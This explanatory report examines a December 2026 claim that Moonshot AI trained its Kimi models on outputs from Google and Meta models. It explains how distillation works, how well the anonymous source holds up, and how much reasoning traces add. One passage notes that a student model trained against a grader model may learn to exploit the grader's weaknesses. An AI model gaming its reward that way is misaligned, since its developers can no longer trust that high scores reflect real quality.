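# Moonshot AI's reported use of Google and Meta model outputs to train Kimi

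## What is distillation, and who is Moonshot AI?

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely do this with their own models. It becomes contentious when a company uses a competitor's model without permission, as US companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of doing. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup that makes the Kimi family of language models, is one of the developers under suspicion. In late November 2026, Reuters reported, citing one unnamed person, that Moonshot had begun training on the outputs of Google and Meta models.

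### How a language model learns

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the predictions.

In pretraining, the long first phase, the developer feeds the model an enormous collection of text and compares its prediction for each next token with the token that follows. When the prediction is wrong, the training process adjusts the model's weights slightly towards the right answer. After trillions of these corrections, the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of programming, because they all help it predict the next token. But it is still a poor assistant. It may well respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

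Post-training is the later and usually shorter phase that makes the model useful. The developer first trains it on examples of requests with good replies, then uses reinforcement learning, which means setting it tasks and rewarding successful attempts, such as code that passes its tests. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the newest Kimi model, K3.1 Pro, as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more compute (processing power) spent on post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. On Moonshot's in-house test of long coding jobs, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for K3.

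Paying people to write good examples is expensive, but a stronger model can produce millions of them. This is the main reason to use distillation.

### Teachers and students

In distillation, a model called the student trains on the outputs of another model, called the teacher. In the simplest version, the developer sends the teacher many prompts, stores each prompt with its reply, and post-trains the student on the pairs as though an expert had written them. US companies count suspected distillation in exchanges, each consisting of one request and its reply.

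An outsider can normally train a student only on the text of the teacher's replies, but a company that distils its own model can also use the teacher's internal activity, or the probability the teacher gave to every token it might have written.

Developers distil their own models to cut costs. The largest models are slow and expensive to run, and a smaller student can keep most of the teacher's ability on a given kind of task while answering faster and more cheaply, sometimes on a phone. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, classes this as authorised distillation, along with training on another developer's open model if the licence permits it. The Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The German broadcaster DW reports in *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) that AI labs worldwide distil to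 a limited extent.

"Adversarial distillation" is the US companies' and government's name for distillation without the permission of the teacher's developer, usually at scale and concealed. Whether distillation is permitted depends on the terms of use, meaning the contract a user accepts with a service or the licence that comes with downloaded weights. The procedure can be technically identical either way. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every method it lists also has benign uses, which makes detection hard. The Forum often calls people who carry out adversarial distillation "malicious actors", but its founders sell the models in question and so have a commercial interest in how the practice is described.

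Distillation still requires chips. The student model's quality depends partly on how many outputs its developer can collect and partly on how much compute the developer has for training.

### Final answers and reasoning traces

Most leading models now write out their working at length, in what is called a reasoning trace, before they answer. For a hard math problem, the final answer may be a single number, while the trace runs to pages of attempts, checks and corrections. A student model trained only on the number learns little about how to reach it. The trace shows the method, which is why the Frontier Model Forum ranks traces among the prime targets of adversarial distillation.

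Partly for this reason, companies typically hide the full trace from users. Moonshot is more open with its own. The programmer Simon Willison tried K3.1 Pro on its launch day and could save the reasoning trace to a file next to the answer (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

### Closed and open-weight models

Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights and everyone else uses the model through an app or an API, a paid interface that lets programs send it requests. The developer can therefore log customers' requests, refuse some of them and shut down accounts.

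Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them on their own machines, where the developer cannot see how they are used. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, and lists Kimi as open-weight. The distinction matters to Moonshot's case because a person who downloads Kimi gets the parameters but no record of the text used to train them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined supplied the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

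### The company

Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor who had earlier worked at Meta and Google, co-founded Moonshot in early 2023. The company's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after Yang's favourite Pink Floyd album. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, a yearly projection from current sales, rose from $200 million in April 2026 to $300 million by June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026).

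Moonshot's backers include the Chinese internet groups Alibaba and Tencent, and in May 2026 it raised over $2 billion more from a group that included the delivery company Meituan and the state-owned operator China Mobile, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). By October a private funding round had valued the company at around $50 billion, and it aimed to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027, according to Kitson's *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (2026). That valuation is more than 160 times the June revenue figure, though revenue has presumably grown since.

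Moonshot gives its model weights away and earns money by selling access to the same models through its own apps and API. In September, China Money Network described Moonshot's talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi on their clouds in return for a share of the revenue. Google was therefore a prospective business partner some weeks before Reuters named Google's models as a source of Kimi's training data. Moonshot rents the compute it trains on, and demand for Kimi K3 has strained its capacity.

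### The Kimi models

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and K2.5 in January 2026. It also released several other versions, including K2 Thinking, K2.6 and a coding model, K2.7 Code.

Kimi K3 followed on 16 July 2026 and drew far more attention. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, making it by far the largest open-weight model then available and almost twice the size of V4, from Moonshot's Chinese rival DeepSeek. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to a count by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Independent testing gave similar results. Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines each model's results on the same set of tests into an Intelligence Index, scored K3 at 57, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

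Some of this clearly came from Moonshot's own engineering. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes a new way of passing information between the network's layers. In Moonshot's experiments, it matched a standard design while using 20% less training compute. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models closely, saw K3 as the work of a Chinese lab doing known things well and at scale, from data and algorithms to training environments. At launch, he wrote in the Interconnects newsletter's *Kimi K3* that the model would bring open models closer to the frontier than at any time since DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. This doesn't rule out distillation, since "data" can include another model's outputs.

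Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Like K3, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. It is a mixture of experts, which means it uses only part of the network for each token. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) puts that part at about 104 billion parameters. This makes the model much cheaper to run than its total size suggests, but few organisations own the hardware to hold it.

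### Where Kimi stands in December 2026

K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model, and the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka estimates that it trails the best US models by about three months. His *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses scores from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which is built for comparing models over time, to measure how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each open model. As of 3 December, K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, compared with 323 for Amazon's Ergo, the leading US open-weight model, and 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier.

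The lag was 64 days counting to the release of Kimi's weights, or 52 counting to the October launch on Moonshot's own service. Both are shorter than the usual gap between open and closed models, which Mozilla put at a little over four months in September. Raschka cautions that closed labs may have had models this good in private for some time before releasing them.

Kimi trails the leading models by more on harder tests. At launch, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of the index that gives 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but Kimi scored 46. Kimi had the best score of any model, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. But it scored only 37% on a set of very hard expert questions,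 against 68% for Opus 5.5, and 34% on scientific research tasks, against 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Newer models now lead the index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's newest model 65, 19 points above Kimi's October result, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second.

Amazon found the same pattern when it launched Ergo on 1 December. In the tests Amazon (2026) published, Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on DeepSWE, a common software benchmark, with 77.9% to Opus 5.5's 71.3%. On software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which it had kept out of training data, Kimi scored only 58.6%, compared with 65.4% for Ergo and 85.3% for Opus 5.5. Amazon picked those tasks and was promoting Ergo, so Ergo's lead over Kimi may be overstated. Amazon's choice of tasks is less likely to explain why Kimi trailed the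 closed models, since GPT-6 Astra also scored above 80%.

Distillation could explain these numbers, but so could training on tasks like the public benchmarks without a teacher model. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW in July that distilling resembles teaching pupils to pass tests without fully understanding the subject. A model trained that way might well do better on familiar tests than on private ones. Neaher also credited much of K3's success to talent, infrastructure and resources.

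The source of Kimi's training data matters commercially because Moonshot charges half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and is asking investors and cloud companies to put money into a model whose origins its rivals dispute. It matters politically because in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions on Chinese models over alleged theft of intellectual property, and President Trump threatened to block US access to them. Beijing rejected the accusations as baseless and called the threats "technological bullying".

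## What did the November 2026 reports say, and who is the source?

Reuters reported on 26 November 2026 that Moonshot had started training on Google and Meta outputs, citing a single unnamed person. Other outlets repeated the claim over the next four days, but they relied on Reuters and had no evidence of their own.

### The Reuters story

Reuters was writing mainly about delays. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the version published in Singapore by The Business Times, opens with two Chinese developers whose next big models may arrive late, Moonshot and its rival Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI). Z.AI had planned to release a model called GLM-5.5 in November but had not done so. Reuters attributed the delays to OpenAI and Anthropic becoming better at preventing distillation, and to a US rule that took effect on 19 November and restricts Chinese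 companies' access to advanced US chips in overseas data centres.

Moonshot's use of Google's and Meta's models was a supporting detail about how one of the two companies was coping. The headline and opening paragraphs don't mention Google or Meta.

Constantin (2026) reported that detail in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, published on the technology site The Next Web about five and a half hours after the Singapore copy appeared. Constantin wrote that Moonshot "has begun distilling" from Google and Meta models, that safeguards against distillation had slowed its work, and that the two companies' latest releases had made their models attractive substitutes.

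The sourcing varies from claim to claim:

| Claim | Reuters' source |
|---|---|
| Moonshot has begun distilling Google and Meta models | One person familiar with Moonshot |
| Safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot's work | One person familiar with Moonshot |
| Google's and Meta's latest releases made them attractive substitutes | One person familiar with Moonshot |
| Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5 in November | Two people familiar with the matter |
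| Safeguards against distillation partly held up GLM-5.5 | One of those two people |
| The gap between Moonshot's major releases could double if it loses overseas compute | "People familiar with the matter" |

The claim about Google and Meta comes from only one source. The Business Times headline ends with the word "sources", which could easily lead readers to think that several people had confirmed everything in the story.

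The claim that safeguards slowed Moonshot is somewhat better supported, because a person familiar with Z.AI, presumably not the Moonshot source, described the same problem there. Reuters went further and wrote that the efforts of OpenAI and Anthropic "have slowed Chinese AI development". That is a broad conclusion to draw from a few people's accounts of two companies, and the source familiar with Z.AI blamed the safeguards for only part of the delay.

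This claim is also awkward for Moonshot, which had denied earlier accusations in July. Better defences at OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly have slowed the company unless it had been distilling their models, or trying to.

### How other outlets retold it

On 27 November the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (the Liberty Times) called the story a Reuters exclusive in *OpenAI、Anthropic反蒸餾奏效 中國Kimi遭爆轉向Google、Meta模型* (2026). It added background that Reuters' source had not supplied, reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures suggesting that their newer defences sharply reduce what distillers can collect, and that in February Google published an investigation of attempts to distil its Gemini models. The figures make it more believable that Moonshot had trouble continuing to distil OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but they don't help identify which models it turned to instead.

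On the same day, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) retold the story on Paktechstan, a small technology news site, with more on the chip rules. On 30 November, TechRepublic published *Moonshot AI Reportedly Uses Google and Meta Outputs* (Abdullahi, 2026), which attributed the claim to "a person familiar with Moonshot's operations" who had spoken to Reuters.

The retellings help check what Reuters reported. Constantin and Faisal wrote that Moonshot "has begun" distilling these models, Abdullahi wrote that it has "started", and the Liberty Times wrote that it has begun to turn to them. All four give the same reason. But their agreement doesn't show that the source was right, because if that person was mistaken, all of the articles are mistaken in the same way.

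Reuters placed the claim well below its opening, but The Next Web, TechRepublic and the Liberty Times put it in their headlines. The claim also became a little stronger. TechRepublic's full headline says in the present tense that Moonshot uses Google and Meta outputs "to Train Models" and doesn't suggest that the practice is new, although it includes "reportedly" and Abdullahi's opening paragraphs are more careful. The Liberty Times headline is about Kimi, the model, whereas Reuters' source was talking about Moonshot, the company.

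### "Has begun distilling" and "trained on"

Reuters did not report that the Kimi model people can use today learned from Google's and Meta's models, though the headlines could easily give that impression. Nobody has publicly tied any released Kimi model to the outputs in the story.

Before a developer uses a new teacher model's outputs in a model meant for release, it has to send the prompts, collect the replies, discard the bad ones, and train a small or experimental student model to see whether the data helps. If "distilling" is meant strictly, Moonshot has already trained a model. In ordinary speech, though, someone at the company might well say that it had "begun distilling" when it had only started collecting replies. Some of the data a developer collects never goes into a finished model.

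The dates suggest, but don't prove, that the current Kimi is unaffected. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro about three weeks before Reuters reported that the company had begun the distillation. If the distillation began in November, it didn't affect those weights. But the start date is unknown, and if Moonshot started in the summer, it could have used Google or Meta outputs in K3.1 Pro's post-training.

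The source referred to the "latest releases" from Google and Meta, but Reuters did not name them. Their release dates would narrow down when any distillation took place, since Moonshot cannot have distilled a model before it came out.

Moonshot would most likely use the new data to train Kimi K4, its next flagship, which the chip rules may delay. It could also use the data sooner, in one of the smaller updates it releases between flagships.

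### What is missing from the story

Several facts that would decide how serious the matter is have not appeared in any account of the Reuters story:

- Which Google and Meta models Moonshot used. The Liberty Times pointed out that Reuters did not name the versions. Both companies have released open-weight models as well as closed ones.
- How many exchanges were involved. When Anthropic accused Moonshot in September, it gave a figure of more than 23 million. Here there is no figure at all, and the word "distilling" would cover both a trial with a few thousand replies and a campaign large enough to shape a flagship model.
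- How Moonshot got access. It might have used accounts in its own name, accounts that hid who was behind them, a reseller, a cloud provider or downloaded weights. Without knowing this, or which models were involved, it is impossible to say whether Moonshot broke anyone's terms of use.
- Whether it collected reasoning traces or only final answers.
- When it began, and which Kimi model the data is for.
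- Whether Moonshot has given up on OpenAI and Anthropic. "Substitutes", Constantin's word, suggests that it has switched teachers. But the safeguards have made the old ones harder to copy, which is not the same as impossible, and Moonshot may simply have added two more.

Even the label "adversarial distillation" is premature because of the first and third gaps. Given the history between Moonshot and the US companies, most readers will assume that Moonshot lacked permission, which may be true but is unconfirmed.

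### The companies' responses

Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment. Four days later, Abdullahi repeated that line and reported nothing newer from any of them. As of early December, none of the three companies appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the reports.

The lack of response doesn't reveal much. "Did not immediately respond" means only that no answer had arrived when Reuters published, and companies often ignore questions about anonymous claims. Moonshot's silence may be slightly more significant than the others', since it answered accusations in July, but a company preparing to list its shares has reason to be careful about any public statement, true or not.

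Google and Meta may not know whether the claim is true. To confirm it, they would have to find Moonshot's requests among those of all their other customers, and there would be no requests to find if Moonshot used downloaded weights. Google may also have a commercial reason to say little, given its talks with Moonshot about hosting Kimi.

### How far one anonymous source can be trusted

How reliable the claim is depends heavily on who this person is, and "familiar with Moonshot" covers many possibilities. An engineer who prepares Kimi's training data would know firsthand which teacher models the company uses, and a manager who approves the spending might too. An investor or a supplier could also be familiar with Moonshot, but might only be repeating something heard in a meeting. Reuters' journalists presumably know the person's role and thought the person credible enough to quote, but readers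 can't check that judgement.

The source's anonymity is not suspicious in itself. An employee who openly described such a practice would probably lose their job, and US officials have threatened to punish the practice with sanctions.

The person's motives are harder to assess. Moonshot probably did not invent the claim, which is damaging to the company while it is seeking investors and cloud partners. A rival or a disgruntled former employee might have wanted to cause that damage. Someone close to the company might also have wanted to blame slow progress on American safeguards rather than on its real causes. There is no evidence for any of these possibilities, but there is also no second account that would reveal a bias.

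According to Reuters, its source said that Moonshot had started using Google and Meta models and explained why. Someone inside the company could know both. But even a truthful, well-placed source's account could not show that the outputs had made a particular Kimi model better. That would require records of the training data and a comparison with a model trained without those outputs.

Other reporting gives the claim some support. Reuters also learned that Moonshot was looking for compute in Europe, which, as Faisal noted, confirmed an earlier CNBC story. At least one of Reuters' sources therefore seems to have known about Moonshot's business, though this may not have been the source who talked about distillation.

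The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* is more directly relevant. It cites "people with direct knowledge of the matter", which means more than one source, described in stronger terms than Reuters used for its own. They say Chinese developers are rushing to distil Google's latest Gemini models because Anthropic and OpenAI have cracked down. Reuters heard the same explanation, but The Information's sources apply it to many Chinese companies.

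The article's summary does not name Moonshot, and Reuters' source could conceivably be among the people The Information spoke to, which would make the two reports less independent than they look. Still, if many Chinese developers are turning to Gemini, it would be a little surprising if Moonshot were not among them, because it needs new training data and both Anthropic and OpenAI have accused people linked to it of distillation. The summary does not mention Meta, and Reuters' source is so far the only one for that half of the claim.

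## How does training on another model's outputs work, and how much does it add?

How much a student model gains from distillation depends on what the teacher model's replies contain and how capable the student already was. Moonshot has a very large pretrained model of its own, so a teacher's outputs could probably improve particular skills, such as coding, cheaply, but they couldn't replace the pretraining.

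### From prompts to training data

The choice of prompts determines which skills the student can pick up. A developer that doesn't have enough prompts can get a language model to write more. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), an early study of copying ChatGPT, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues started with ten factual questions and their answers. They repeatedly showed ChatGPT five examples and asked for similar ones, until they had 6,000 more.

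Prompts for agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools, take more work because each prompt needs tools and a goal. The Kimi Team's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how Moonshot builds them. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub, generated over 20,000 artificial ones, and created thousands of simulated agents with different combinations of tools. It then generated tasks for each agent, along with a list of criteria for success. Moonshot says it built this system to train its own model, but a developer could give the same tasks to a competitor's model.

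The most useful prompts are problems the teacher model can solve and the student model can't. The student learns little from problems it can already solve, and the teacher's failed attempts aren't worth copying. Developers therefore tend to send many similar requests in a few areas. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* lists this pattern among the hallmarks of distillation.

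The developer may request several replies to each prompt, because a model's answers vary. If the teacher solves a problem half the time, four independent attempts will include at least one correct solution about 94% of the time. If it solves the problem one time in five, that figure is about 59%.

Next, the developer filters the replies. It can check math answers against known solutions and run code against tests. For tasks without such a check, another model can judge the reply. Moonshot used both methods for K2. A language model compared each simulated session with its rubric, and coding tasks ran in real software environments. Moonshot kept only the successful sessions.

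Filtering can sometimes make a student better than its teacher's average, because the student trains mainly on the teacher's successes. But filtering can't supply solutions that the teacher never found. Where there is no test or known answer to check outputs against, the quality of the data is also limited by how well the judge can tell good outputs from bad ones.

### What the student learns from each reply

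The student then trains on the remaining replies by predicting the next token, as it did in pretraining. Call the prompt x and the tokens of the teacher's reply y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_T. At every position, the student assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Training reduces a number called the loss:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T

Here p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote, given the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the loss would be zero if the student gave each of the teacher's tokens a probability of 1. The lower the probability of a token, the more it adds to the loss.

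Suppose the reply has three tokens, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The loss is 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22, or about 2.3. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.38, and the student is now much more likely to write that reply itself. Gudibande and colleagues calculated the loss only on ChatGPT's replies, not on the users' questions. This is the usual practice, because the student is meant to learn to answer like the teacher.

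This formula gives no extra weight to the tokens that matter most, so a polite opening phrase can count as much as the step that solves the problem. The teacher's tone and layout also recur in thousands of replies, while a given fact may appear only once, so the student can learn the teacher's style long before it learns the content.

The other weakness is that during training, the student always predicts the next token of the teacher's text. When people use the student, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. If the teacher rarely made those mistakes, the student has seen few examples of how to recover from them. This is one reason developers usually follow this kind of training with reinforcement learning.

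### Training on text or on probabilities

A developer with fuller access to the teacher can train the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities, rather than just the tokens it happened to write. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If q(v) is the teacher's probability for a possible next token v, and p(v) is the student's, the divergence at that position is:

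D(q‖p) = Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)], summed over every token v in the vocabulary

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. For example, a teacher model explaining where a software bug lies might give "parser" a probability of 60%, "lexer" 30% and "cache" 10%. A developer who only has the text sees one of these words, most likely "parser". The probabilities also show that "lexer" was a plausible alternative and "cache" was unlikely. If the student model gave the same words 50%, 25% and 25%, the divergence would be about 0.07, mostly because the student's probability for "cache" is too high.

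Training on the teacher's text and training on its probabilities have the same target. If a developer collected an unlimited number of replies to a prompt, the average loss on the text would equal the total divergence plus a constant that the student can't affect. Training on the probabilities takes far fewer replies, because a single position in one reply can provide information that would otherwise take many samples to estimate.

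Closed services usually hide these probabilities, as Gudibande and colleagues note, but a developer that has downloaded an open-weight model can read all of them. The developer can also run the student's writing through the teacher and see which tokens the teacher would have chosen differently. However, models from different companies usually divide text into tokens differently, so comparing their probabilities takes extra work.

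This difference matters for the Reuters claim. If Moonshot used a closed Google model, it probably got only text. If it downloaded an open-weight model from Google or Meta, it could also have used the model's probabilities and learned more from each reply.

### Using the teacher as a grader

A teacher model can also grade the student's own attempts during reinforcement learning, instead of writing text for the student to train on. Automated tests can score code, but no simple test can check whether an essay is well argued or a research plan is sensible, so developers often use a strong language model to grade that kind of work.

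Suppose a student model writes four answers to the same question and the teacher model scores them 8, 5, 4 and 3 out of 10, for an average of 5. Training makes the tokens of the first answer more likely because it scored above the average, makes those of the last two less likely because they scored below it, and leaves the second roughly as it was. After many rounds, the student produces more answers of the kind the teacher rates highly.

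Because the student learns from its own writing, this approach avoids the problem of training only on the teacher's text. The student may even write better answers than the teacher, since recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. But the student may also learn to exploit the teacher's weaknesses as a grader. If the teacher favours long or confident answers, the student will become long-winded or overconfident.

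The Frontier Model Forum describes a more ambitious version, in which the developer prompts the teacher to explain its grading criteria and how it finds and weighs errors. The developer can then use these explanations as training data. A developer can also submit a draft chain of reasoning for the teacher to criticise and improve. In another method the Forum lists, the developer trains a separate model to distinguish the teacher's replies from the student's, and trains the student until that model can no longer tell them apart.

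According to AI News, one of the campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 asked Claude to grade against a rubric. The companies' counts of exchanges may therefore include requests for grades as well as answers. A grade can be very short, so these counts are an unreliable measure of how much text the student model trained on.

Moonshot has published a method for training K2 on open-ended tasks without an outside grader. K2 compared pairs of its own answers against written criteria, and training rewarded the answers it preferred. Moonshot kept updating K2's judgement using tasks with checkable answers, so that its grading would not drift too far from actual success.

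### How much reasoning traces add

Anthropic has measured how much more a student model learns from full reasoning traces than from summaries of them. It published the result alongside *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), which describes how it now protects Claude. Anthropic distilled Claude Opus 4.8 using either the model's full traces or summaries of them, then tested the resulting models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects.

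The model trained on full traces scored 80.4% and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Out of 500 problems, the first model solved 402 and the second solved 359, so the first had about 30% fewer failures. With that many problems, chance variation in their difficulty would rarely produce so large a gap.

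The experiment shows the value of the full trace but not of distillation overall, because 许's article does not give the student's score before training. It does not name the student either. The summaries added almost nothing if the student started at 70%, but if it started at 40%, they added more than 30 points and the full traces only added to an already large gain. The result also rests on a single, well-known coding test and came from a company with a strong interest in showing that its hidden traces are worth protecting.

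OpenAI reported a similar finding in November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, first with examples and then with a small amount of reinforcement learning. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that students trained on exact traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries, but does not give the size of the gap.

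Academic work suggests the advantage of having a model's full hidden traces may not last. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers usually test a student too early, straight after distillation, whereas a real developer would then train it with reinforcement learning. In the paper's experiments, students given only approximate traces improved as much after this further training as students given the full hidden ones.

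The amount of reinforcement learning may explain the apparent conflict with OpenAI's result. OpenAI used only a little, which may not have been enough for the students trained on summaries to catch up. If that is right, full traces mainly save compute, because a student that has seen the teacher's method needs less trial and error to find one that works. This would make them especially valuable to Moonshot, which is good at reinforcement learning but short of chips.

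Developers have wanted these traces for some time. Google used to show users Gemini's full reasoning, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that some prominent early research on reasoning models built on it. In the newsletter's view, Google probably began hiding the traces because it feared distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* alleges that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning in a later phase of its campaign.

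### Why the base model still matters

In 2023, many people in the industry thought anyone could cheaply match ChatGPT by training a small open model on its replies. Gudibande and colleagues tested this by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, small by today's standards, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. Most of that output came from conversations users had posted online.

In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the copies did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. They had learned ChatGPT's style. In one example, a copy explained a machine-learning method in ChatGPT's format, with an overview followed by a list of differences, but the content was completely wrong.

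Narrow imitation worked much better. When the researchers trained a model only on the 6,000 factual questions and answers ChatGPT had generated, its accuracy on similar questions rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's. They also found that starting with a larger pretrained model helped far more than adding more ChatGPT text. They argued that ChatGPT had learned much more from the web during its own pretraining, and that a comparatively small set of replies couldn't make up the difference.

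Distillation could still be useful to Moonshot. The researchers trained weak base models on ordinary chat replies without reasoning traces, and did no reinforcement learning afterwards. They also said that imitation could be a good way to avoid paying people to write training examples if the base model was strong enough. Moonshot's base model is strong enough. K2 has about 80 times as many parameters as the largest model in the 2023 study, and K3 has more than 200 times as many.

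Post-training can bring out abilities that a strong base model has already learned in pretraining. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the model on text alone was enough to get it reasoning about images, and that adding visual examples designed by people made it generalise worse. Moonshot's explanation is that K2.5 had probably already learned how images relate to text in pretraining. In such cases, a fairly small number of examples can have a large effect, but only because of the earlier pretraining.

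Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has twice trained a finished Kimi model further, and its results give a rough measure of how much more post-training can add. It used reinforcement learning, so the results show the effect of post-training in general, not of training on a teacher's outputs. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports raising Kimi K2.7's score on FrontierCode, Cognition's own coding benchmark, from 30.1% to 42.3%. *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) reports a smaller gain from the stronger K3, from 44.2% to 50%.

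The same figures show the value of a better starting model. Before Cognition did any work on it, K3 beat SWE-1.7 on all four tests that Cognition published. On the software benchmark DeepSWE, K3 scored 68.5% against SWE-1.7's 37.7%. Some of that lead may have come from Moonshot's post-training, and so possibly from distillation, but K3 was also a much larger model.

Post-training sometimes makes a much bigger difference. On Terminal-Bench 4, the test of command-line work, Cognition reports a score of 21.5% for K3, which Cognition's own training raised to 27.3%. K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot describes as K3 with much more post-training, later scored 67% in Artificial Analysis' tests. The testers may have used different setups, but that is unlikely to account for most of the 45-point gain. Yet K3.1 Pro remained far behind Claude Opus 5.5 on very hard expert questions. Gudibande and colleagues found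 roughly the same pattern, with large gains on the kinds of task that the training covers and much smaller ones on broad knowledge. Training without a teacher model could also produce this pattern.

People who have studied distillation's wider effect disagree about its size, or at least about what to emphasise. Anthropic says that distillation lets companies imitate leading models in a fraction of the usual time and cost, and that it has done a lot to help overseas labs keep up. Toner (2026), in written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, agreed that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies extracting capabilities from American models, but called distillation "far from the only factor". Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urged policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they impose new restrictions. The experiments fit Toner's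 view best. They show that a teacher's outputs can be very useful, but every student started from a base model that somebody had already paid to train.

### How much text the alleged exchanges contain

Anthropic has attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot in one accusation and more than 23 million in another. Both sets of exchanges contain far less text than the 15.5 trillion tokens Moonshot used to pretrain K2.

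Nobody has published the average length of the exchanges, so any estimate has to assume one. A detailed answer with some reasoning might be 2,000 tokens long. A long agent session, in which the model reads files, runs commands and corrects its mistakes, might take 20,000.

| Exchanges | Assumed tokens in each | Total tokens | Compared with K2's pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 million | 2,000 | 6.8 billion | 0.04% |
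| 23 million | 2,000 | 46 billion | 0.3% |
| 3.4 million | 20,000 | 68 billion | 0.4% |
| 23 million | 20,000 | 460 billion | 3% |

The amount that Moonshot could have trained on is probably lower than these totals. Each exchange includes the prompt, which Moonshot would have written itself. In an agent session, each new request usually repeats the conversation so far, so the same text can be counted many times. Filtering would remove more text. The percentages would also be lower for K3 if Moonshot pretrained it on more text than K2, as seems likely.

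On the other hand, 20,000 tokens may not be an unreasonably high assumption. 许 reports that Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens' worth of paid traffic from distillers. That figure covers every suspected distiller and presumably includes prompts, so it can't be used to estimate Moonshot's share, but it suggests that these campaigns involve a lot of text.

Even the lowest total is very large for post-training, at 45 times the biggest dataset that Gudibande and colleagues used. Moonshot's system for generating K2's tool-use examples produced tens of thousands of them, but Moonshot would still have had 340,000 exchanges if it had thrown away nine out of ten of the 3.4 million.

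The highest total, 460 billion tokens, would also be enough to affect the end of pretraining. Moonshot finished K2's pretraining with 400 billion tokens at a lower learning rate, then 60 billion tokens of longer documents, which coincidentally also total 460 billion. Developers often save their best data for this stage, but there is no evidence that Moonshot used a competitor's outputs there.

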